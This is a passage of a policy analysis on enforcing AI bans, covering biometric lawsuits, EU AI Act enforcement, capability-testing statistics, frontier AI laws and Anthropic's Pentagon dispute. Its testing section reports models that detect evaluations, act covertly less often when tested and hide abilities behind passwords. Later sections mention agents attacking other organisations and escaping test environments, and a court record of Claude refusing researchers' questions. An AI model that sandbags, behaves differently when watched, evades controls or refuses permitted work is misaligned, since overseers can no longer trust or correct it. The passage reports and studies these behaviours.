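Lawsuits are a much greater threat to companies in Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face. People can sue without showing that they lost money or were otherwise harmed, and can claim 1,000 dollars for a negligent violation or 5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A shop that negligently scanned 10,000 customers without written consent could owe 10 million dollars. Facebook settled a case under this law for 650 million dollars.

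The law led to two very different settlements with Clearview. In 2022, the company settled with the American Civil Liberties Union and groups representing people such as survivors of domestic violence. It agreed to stop giving most private companies and individuals across the United States access to its face database. It also agreed not to sell access to any public body in Illinois, including the police, for five years, though police elsewhere could remain customers.

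The second settlement, which a federal judge approved in March 2025, was meant to compensate people whose photographs Clearview had collected. The company could not afford a large payment, so it gave the victims a claim on 23 per cent of its value, worth about 52 million dollars at the time of the deal. They will receive more if Clearview prospers. The attorneys general of more than 20 states objected, partly because the deal did not stop the conduct behind the lawsuit. The first settlement involved little money but did much more to restrict how people use the technology.

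The Illinois law also exempts state and local government, so it offers no remedy against the police. The limit on police in Illinois came from terms Clearview agreed to.

### Rite Aid obeyed, while Clearview stayed away

People can sue over a facial recognition scan only if they know it happened. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for shoplifters without telling customers, and it discouraged staff from revealing the system. Reuters exposed the programme in July 2020, and the company switched it off.

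The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, could demand internal records that no customer had. According to its complaint against Rite Aid, a single entry on the watchlist set off more than 900 alerts in under a week at more than 130 stores across the country. No American statute banned the system, so the FTC used its general power over unfair business practices and argued that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

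Besides imposing the five-year ban, the FTC's December 2023 order required Rite Aid to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. The order did not include a fine. It came more than three years after the unlawful scanning stopped, when Rite Aid was already bankrupt. The company closed its last stores in 2025, less than halfway through the ban.

European data protection authorities have imposed much larger penalties on Clearview, for collecting and analysing people's faces without a legal basis.

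| Country | Penalty | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (2022) | The authority also ordered Clearview to delete Italians' data |
| Greece | €20 million (2022) | The authority also banned further collection |
| France | €20 million (2022) | Another €5.2 million in 2023, because Clearview had not shown that it obeyed |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024) | Clearview called the decision unenforceable |
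| Britain | £7.5 million (2022) | One tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, but a higher one sent the case back in 2025 |

The penalties in euros total 95.7 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb said the company had ignored the European authorities, and filed a criminal complaint in Austria in the hope of holding its managers personally responsible. Clearview has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there, so authorities have no obvious assets to seize.

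A company with shops in Europe is more likely to pay its fines. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona 3.15 million euros for scanning shoppers' faces to detect people whom courts had barred from its stores. Mercadona paid 2.52 million after a discount for prompt payment. That is more than several countries seem to have collected from Clearview, although Clearview's penalties totalled about 30 times Mercadona's fine.

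The AI Act allows larger fines than these for indiscriminate face scraping, but a higher maximum will make no difference to a company that has already declined to pay.

### Has anyone been fined under Article 5?

No authority appears to have announced a fine or formal decision under Article 5 of the AI Act by early December 2026. The article's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but enforcement started in stages. People often give 2 August 2025 as the start of enforcement because the Act's general rules on penalties took effect that day, which was also the deadline for member states to name their regulators. In its May 2026 review, however, the European Commission dated the rules on enforcing the bans to 2 August 2026. Member states told the Commission during the review that their enforcement mechanisms were not yet working.

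Any claim that a company paid a penalty under Article 5 in 2025 or early 2026 is therefore doubtful unless it names the authority and the decision. Some fines are easy to mistake for AI Act penalties. For example, authorities fined Clearview over face scraping, which Article 5 now forbids, but they did so under data protection law.

The FTC took more than three years to conclude its case against Rite Aid, so four months without a fine is weak evidence that the new powers don't work. An authority must also show that a system meets every condition of a ban and, as the Bundesnetzagentur notes, assess each case individually. To act against a call centre, it would have to prove that the software infers emotions, does so from voices or faces, and is aimed at staff rather than customers, and much of that evidence is on the company's computers.

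Some enforcement may also happen in private. The Commission's AI Office gained powers over prohibited practices and general-purpose models in August, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The office has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", and to use formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. These talks might fix a problem faster than a prosecution, but they give other companies no precedent to follow, and the public can't tell whether the office is negotiating firmly or doing nothing.

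### The first days of the ban on AI-made intimate images

The ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent began on 2 December 2026, and journalists tested it the same morning. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still reachable in Germany and Italy. The ten sites together had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, according to the web analytics company Similarweb, and more than 38 million worldwide.

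Mantzarlis and his co-author, Benjamin Shultz, uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to each of the ten sites. None rejected it because of its content. Eight began to undress the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main precaution was to ask users to tick a box or click through a warning to confirm that they had consent.

Several reports soon repeated the finding that nine sites were still online, but they all described one joint analysis, so the finding is less well supported than it looks. Politico credited it to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. A press release from the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026) credited Agora and Indicator, the publication Mantzarlis writes for. The release puts the number of sites that produced a free nude at five instead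 of six, and nothing published with either figure explains the difference.

The test is good evidence that the sites were operating, but weaker evidence that each one broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the picture did not exist. The researchers made this choice for ethical reasons, so the test did not show what the sites do with a photograph of a real person. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process pictures or a legally protected way to test them with donated images of real people. A test with donated images would have to focus on whether the site asks for proof of consent, since the donors would have agreed to it.

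The European Commission began with larger companies. On the ban's first day, it sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to its announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It asked how they had assessed the risk that their services spread undressing apps, and what they were doing to prevent it. The requests are not accusations. The Commission sent them under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, because the AI Act's ban applies to those who supply or use the AI system.

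It makes sense to start with the companies the sites depend on, because they are easier to find than the sites' operators may be. According to Grüne, all ten sites used the internet services company Cloudflare, eight let users log in with a Google account, and at least five took payment through firms such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. Losing a payment provider causes problems for a site even if its owner ignores EU regulators.

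Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, had argued in October for legal duties on these intermediaries. They criticised EU rules for acting only after the harm, relying on victims to find and report the images, and putting the strongest duties on the largest platforms when most of the harm is on small sites, often offshore. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. That count includes cases where a page only used a politician's name to advertise an undressing app. The search found live manipulated images of eight members, all women.

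National authorities are supposed to do most of the enforcement, but some countries had none ready. UA.News, citing Politico, reported that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed a regulator about 15 months after the deadline, and that the appointments in eleven other countries were temporary. The Commission said it had written to governments about this. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* reported that Belgium had chosen its telecoms regulator for the central role, but that parliament had not approved the necessary law or set a date for a vote.

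Germany is better prepared. Köver (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that its law giving the job to the Bundesnetzagentur took effect in July, and that the agency has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work. But Berliner Zeitung's *KI-Nacktbilder sind seit 2. Dezember EU-weit verboten* notes that it is still unclear how authorities will deal with suppliers outside the EU, or with models that people run on their own computers. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were also only a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

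Even a successful campaign against the ten sites would leave the models they run on available. Two of the sites sent pictures to a model they labelled as Qwen, which is made by the Chinese company Alibaba and which anyone can download. The Next Web makes a similar point about small AI apps hosted on Hugging Face, which the research group AI Forensics studied. Only 3 per cent of the apps the group audited moderated their output, and some that could produce nude images had never been advertised for that purpose. An authority can find an undressing site with a search engine, but it would have to test apps like these one by one.

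### Four conditions for an enforceable ban

A use ban is easiest to enforce if people can see the banned use, someone has a duty to keep records of it, someone has the right to sue or complain, and authorities can act against the defendant. Few of the cases so far have met all four conditions.

| Case | Visible to those affected? | Useful records? | Who could act? | Defendant within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
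| Police in San Francisco and Austin | No | Some, including emails | City officials, who did little | Yes |
| *Bridges* | Yes, police used a marked van | Policies, but no record of his scan | The person scanned | Yes |
| *Glukhin* | Only after his arrest | None required | The person arrested | No, Russia ignores the court |
| Rite Aid | No | Yes, inside the company | The FTC | Yes, but bankrupt |
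| Clearview in Europe | No | Yes, people could request their own data | Data protection authorities | No |
| Undressing sites | The site is, but not each use of it | Unknown | National regulators, where they exist, and victims | Often not, though their suppliers are |

Legal reach over the defendant seems to be the hardest condition to replace. Journalists can make up for poor records, as they did in Austin, and a regulator can act for people who never knew that a camera had scanned them. But years of decisions against Clearview have not led to any known payment. When the defendant is abroad, lawmakers would do better to put duties on the hosts, app stores and payment firms that serve it than to raise the maximum fine.

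By this measure, the ban on emotion recognition at work should be one of the easier Article 5 bans to enforce. Employees may notice the software or hear about it from colleagues, they can complain to a regulator or go to court, and their employer has premises and a bank account in the EU. The ban on predicting crime from someone's profile will be harder to enforce, because the police rarely tell people that a score prompted a visit.

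Records would help most there, but the duty to keep them has to cover lawful uses too, since an officer who knowingly breaks a ban won't log the breach. A state could require every police force to record each face search or risk score it produces, including who asked for it, and let an outside auditor inspect the log. If this rule had applied to Austin's neighbouring police forces, the auditor could have found all the city's requests without relying on a leaked email.

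## How capability limits are tested and enforced

Supporters of capability limits say a great practical advantage of these limits is that someone can check them before a model is released. An authority enforcing the ban on emotion recognition has to find the schools and offices that break it, but one good test at the developer could cover every product later built on the model.

Capability testing comes after training, so if a model is dangerous, the developer already has it. It is also much better at proving that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

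### What 100 failures prove

A single success shows that a model can do something, but failures are harder to interpret. Suppose testers ask a model 100 times to break into a practice server and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the test cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence:

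(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03

A model that fails all 100 attempts at a task could still have a success rate of about 3 per cent. This estimate comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides three by the number of failures.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out | Successes in a million tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
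| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Testers can send a model thousands of short questions overnight, but making thousands of attempts at long tasks can take months. If each attempt takes an agent a day, 100 copies of the agent would need 100 days to make 10,000 attempts.

The attempts also have to be independent, and they often aren't. If a model either always or never solves a given task, testers who run ten tasks ten times each learn no more from those 100 attempts than from running each task once. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate of 26 per cent.

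Even at a 3 per cent success rate, someone who tried 100 times would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most for hacking, because an attacker can see at once which attempt worked, whereas someone designing a pathogen would have to do slow laboratory work to find out.

A law that put the burden of proof on developers, as the Beijing scientists wanted, would therefore have to specify the success rate it allows, the confidence level it requires and the test conditions.

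### How hard the testers tried

These figures apply only to a model as the testers set it up. Drawing out a model's full ability, called elicitation, takes skill and money. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed ways of improving a finished model, such as giving it tools or better instructions. Most of the methods improved results on a relevant test as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and they typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A developer could therefore honestly report that its model lacks an ability, and a customer with better tools could later find it.

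A company whose model is near a legal limit has little reason to test it thoroughly. Lawmakers could require a minimum testing effort, including how long testers work, what tools the model gets, and whether testers can use and further train a version that does not refuse requests. They could also set the limit well below the level of capability that worries them, in case someone later invents a way to get more out of a model, but this would forbid some models that never become dangerous.

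### When a model recognises the test

Some models can detect when they are being tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and had models classify each one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may well score higher.

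OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test. Models may therefore behave badly more often in ordinary use than in tests.

Models that recognise when they are being tested are a bigger problem for behaviour red lines than for capability red lines, because a model can hide bad behaviour just by behaving well during the test, but would have to do badly on purpose to hide an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues examined whether testers could overcome such deliberate underperformance in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough. However,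 testers need either good examples or a reliable way to grade answers, and they might have neither for a task that no person has done.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. For now, a passed test is useful evidence if outsiders ran it with full access and plenty of time, but weak evidence if the developer ran it quickly on its own.

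### What American states require

The main laws on frontier models rarely specify what a model must be unable to do. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above 500 million dollars a year. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and how they respond if it does. Before releasing a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

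Each company chooses its own thresholds, but the law requires it to follow the framework it publishes and forbids misleading statements about its compliance. If a company has promised not to release a model above a certain level, releasing one could be illegal. The state can therefore enforce promises that used to be voluntary, but this also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise companies to promise less.

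Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody physically, would probably count only if the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law also protects employees who report a serious danger, and they could reveal problems that the company left out of its own reports.

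New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same size thresholds and much of the same language. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to receive the reports, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office can add reporting rules.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter than the final version. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which comes close to a capability red line. The final version has no such rule. It also leaves out a third-party audit that earlier drafts required, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers also cut the maximum penalties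 by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. On 3 September 2026, legislators behind the three states' laws admitted in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that companies were likely to move faster than governments. They asked the leading laboratories to agree immediately on a shared pace of development that third parties could verify, and said such coordination was likely to be the only way to prevent a catastrophe. This suggests that they don't expect disclosure to be enough.

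### What the EU can demand

The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally starts at a tenth of California's computing threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, and offensive hacking, according to a Commission statement quoted by Fortune (2026). The list closely matches the scientists' red lines, but the law requires developers to manage these risks and does not ban any specific capability.

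| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who sets the danger thresholds | The developer | The developer | Mostly the developer, under the regulator's supervision |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
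| Can the regulator take a model off the market? | Not under this law | Not under this law | Yes, in serious cases |

The power to remove a model is the closest any of these laws comes to a capability ban. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how the Commission would first ask for documents and could then evaluate the model itself. In serious cases, the Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to Wilson Sonsini. Because the Commission would act against a single model after an investigation, developers would not know in advance exactly which abilities were off limits.

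The EU can fine a developer for refusing access to a model, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). This could matter in practice, because the EU had already spent months seeking access to Anthropic's model Mythos. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine would be 600 million euros, compared with 1 million dollars for a first violation in New York. The same company could be fined up to 1.4 billion euros for breaking one of the EU's use bans, so selling emotion-recognition systems to schools carries a higher maximum fine than neglecting the danger of biological weapons.

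Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Several others have set up bodies to test AI, but almost none has the power to act on its findings.

### Four months of questions

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some requests concerned safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

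In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other organisations. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more specific questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The reporting requirement therefore misses incidents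 that the companies themselves have not noticed.

By late November the Commission was still collecting information and had not announced any fine or order to withdraw a model. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first, that formal investigations were possible, and that several American states were also investigating. A few months is too short to judge the EU's powers, but two problems are already visible.

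The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, and some lawyers think this puts the summer's incidents outside it. But according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told the press that the exemption ends once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Even if courts accept this reading, the law would apply only after a model had escaped.

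The other problem is a shortage of staff. The unit that holds the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect, according to The Next Web. Uuk reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and others wrote to EU leaders in November, complaining that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results independently, but a unit this small will be able to check very few companies.

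Virkkunen has also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Act doesn't contain that rule, and a company may sell a system with dangerous abilities if it assesses the risks and reduces them enough.

### How ready are the tools for a treaty?

The Commission can fine a company that hides information, but no one can fine a powerful government, so a treaty depends much more on what each country can verify for itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the available methods on the assumption that governments badly want an agreement and that some will use state resources to cheat.

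| Method | What it could show | Readiness in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips in data centres and install cameras | Declared chips have stayed where they were | Possible at once, if governments let inspectors in |
| Chips report their own location | Roughly where each chip is, without a visit | Needs new or added hardware that resists tampering |
| Limits on the data flowing between groups of chips | The chips cannot easily join a large training run | Needs small changes to existing technology |
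| A secure processor attached to each chip | The chip is doing the work its owner declared | One version might take less than two years to design and test |
| Inspectors repeat samples of declared work | The data centre's log is accurate | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Evaluators test a model inside protected hardware | They tested the real model, and neither side's secrets leaked | Simple versions soon, but perhaps not secure against a state |
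| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Almost any claim | Likely to work, with strong precedents |

Most of the methods in the full survey needed years of research, and some may have advanced since. The ones that could start soonest rely on people and access. So does placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which requires permission and good security more than new technology. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outsiders can learn when a company cooperates. A rival government's evaluators would have more trouble getting the same access, because the company would fear they had come to steal its methods.

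Monitoring chips is attractive because few companies can make them and training a leading model takes many. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signal quickly. If it replies within four milliseconds, it is at most about 600 kilometres from the sender, since no signal travels faster than light. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracts the key can make another machine answer in the chip's place.

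Checking what the chips do is harder. Suppose, for illustration, that a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can do 7.2 million chip-hours of work in a 30-day month, and that a forbidden training run needs 2 million. If inspectors can account for 6 million chip-hours, the remaining 1.2 million are too few for a violation. But two such data centres could pool their unexplained hours and have enough. A training method that halved the computing needed would also let one data centre build an equally capable model alone, without crossing a limit defined by computing power. Scher and Thiergart name distributed training and better algorithms among the main difficulties.

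Limiting data flow avoids some of this accounting. Inspectors could let the chips in a group of 128 exchange data quickly with each other but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. That connection would be fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for the constant exchange that a large training run across many groups requires.

All these methods verify computing power more easily than ability. A model small enough to fall below a computing limit might still learn to spread by itself, and Anthropic's experiments with small models suggest this is a realistic worry. To enforce a red line on the ability itself, inspectors would have to run capability evaluations, whose results are uncertain. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of these evaluations is still at an early stage, so many important properties may remain impossible to check even if the security problems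 are solved.

### The chemical and biological weapons conventions

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how American inspectors measured the neutrons given off by warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent because researchers cannot yet examine a model's internal workings and reach a verdict that all experts would accept.

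Chemical and biological weapons are a closer comparison to AI than missiles are, because the materials and knowledge behind them also have peaceful uses. The treaties on these weapons mainly ban activities according to their purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a factory make chlorine to clean drinking water, although armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War. The Biological Weapons Convention lets a laboratory keep dangerous microbes for vaccine research, in amounts that the research justifies. A country with a large drug industry probably has the ability to make such weapons, and neither treaty requires it to give up that ability. In this respect the treaties are more like a ban on uses than like the Beijing red lines.

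The Chemical Weapons Convention includes something close to a capability limit. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, even for permitted purposes like testing gas masks, and inspectors can check this by weighing the stock.

The two treaties differ most in how countries check each other. The chemical treaty has a permanent organisation in The Hague, whose inspectors visit declared sites and confirmed in 2023 that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, despite inspections, but the organisation's investigators gathered evidence and publicly blamed its air force. The biological treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992. Governments tried to add inspections, but the talks collapsed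 in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

Inspectors learn very little by counting copies of a finished AI model, because anyone who has one copy can make as many as they like. The same model may also serve a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. In both respects it is more like a microbe than a nerve agent. A treaty that banned dangerous AI only by purpose, with no inspections, would be as easy to cheat on as the Biological Weapons Convention. But training a new leading model still takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are much harder to hide than a laboratory freezer. Governments therefore have their best chance of verifying a limit before training finishes, and a much poorer one after someone has copied the model.

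## Bans that companies impose on themselves

AI companies have written bans of their own. Some forbid customers from using a product for policing or war, and others commit the company to hold back a model that becomes too dangerous. A company can drop such a ban as quickly as it adopted it, so the ban's value depends on who can check that the company is following it and on whether the company keeps it when doing so becomes expensive.

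### Facial recognition after the 2020 protests

Three large American companies restricted their facial recognition products within four days of each other in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

| Company | Promise | What it left out | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop selling general-purpose facial recognition | Systems built for a particular customer | In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching |
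| Amazon | No police use of its Rekognition software for a year | Groups that look for missing or trafficked people | In 2021 it extended the pause until further notice |
| Microsoft | No sales to American police departments until Congress passes a law based on human rights | Police in other countries | In 2024 it barred American police from using OpenAI's models for facial recognition through its cloud service |

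None of the three has publicly abandoned its promise, but each decides for itself what the promise means. IBM defended the British contract by saying that the system was not general-purpose and would not be used for mass surveillance. In 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had begun a project using Rekognition. Amazon replied that its pause covered only comparing faces in criminal investigations, and the FBI had described a search of images for things like weapons and nudity. Both defences may be correct, but few readers of the 2020 announcements would have guessed that they allowed these contracts.

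The promises also left police free to buy from specialists such as Clearview AI. Amazon said it hoped a year would give Congress time to write rules, and Microsoft said it was waiting for a federal law. More than six years later, Congress has not passed that law.

### Deleting a feature and deleting a pledge

Microsoft's decision on emotion recognition was easier to check. In June 2022 it stopped offering new customers software that inferred emotions from faces, and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. Any customer could then confirm that the feature was gone by asking the service for an emotion score. Microsoft cited scientific doubts similar to those the EU later cited for its ban, but kept some of the technology for an app that describes the world to blind people. The decision probably cost Microsoft little, so it is weaker evidence of what the company would do under pressure.

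Google had much more to gain by dropping its pledge on weapons and surveillance. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Removing the promises broke no law, and nobody outside the company had a legal right to challenge the decision.

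Most company bans are now in usage policies, which customers accept when they sign up. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids customers to infer emotions at work or in schools, or to predict whether someone will commit a crime based only on a profile. The wording comes almost directly from the EU's AI Act, but the policy applies worldwide. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bans predictive policing. Google's policy of December 2024 bans tracking people without their consent, but lets Google make exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Companies can change these policies quickly; OpenAI, for example, removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024.

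A company can check the requests that reach its own servers for breaches of its bans, and it can close a customer's account. It has much less power over a government that runs its model on a classified network.

### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the dispute that followed. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department accepted those terms for some time, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to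 $200 million.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because he considered today's models too unreliable to power them. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital, and offered to help with the research. On mass surveillance, he argued that limiting AI to lawful uses would not prevent it, because much of it is lawful. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

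The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the military had no interest in it or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). The argument was therefore mainly about who should decide which uses are allowed. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made the department's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but thought that a supplier of essential software creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. A department official also testified that Anthropic had expected the military to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception, which, if accurate, would give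 a commander good reason to worry.

But Anthropic had no practical way to block uses it had prohibited. The California court found that the limits were purely contractual. Once the department had Claude, Anthropic could not see the department's requests, change the model or switch it off. If officials had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused, pointing out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor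 could do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. The same day, the official who had written the department's case against the company emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "we are very close here".

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition and said Anthropic would sue.

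### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It won the first on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so.

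Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, might manipulate a system. The majority thought that the way Anthropic trains Claude could restrict military operations even if the company could not change the model afterwards. They also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

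The judges disagreed about the facts as well as the law. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Lin had considered what seem to be the same incidents and found them much less serious. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei had told the department that he did not object to the operation.

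Lin's reading of those incidents is more convincing, because she describes how each one ended. The appeals court is more convincing about the contract, because the department demanded unrestricted use months before the public quarrel. But a failed negotiation explains only why the department would stop buying from Anthropic, which Lin agreed it was free to do, and not why other companies had to stop using Claude in their defence work. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply chain risk too.

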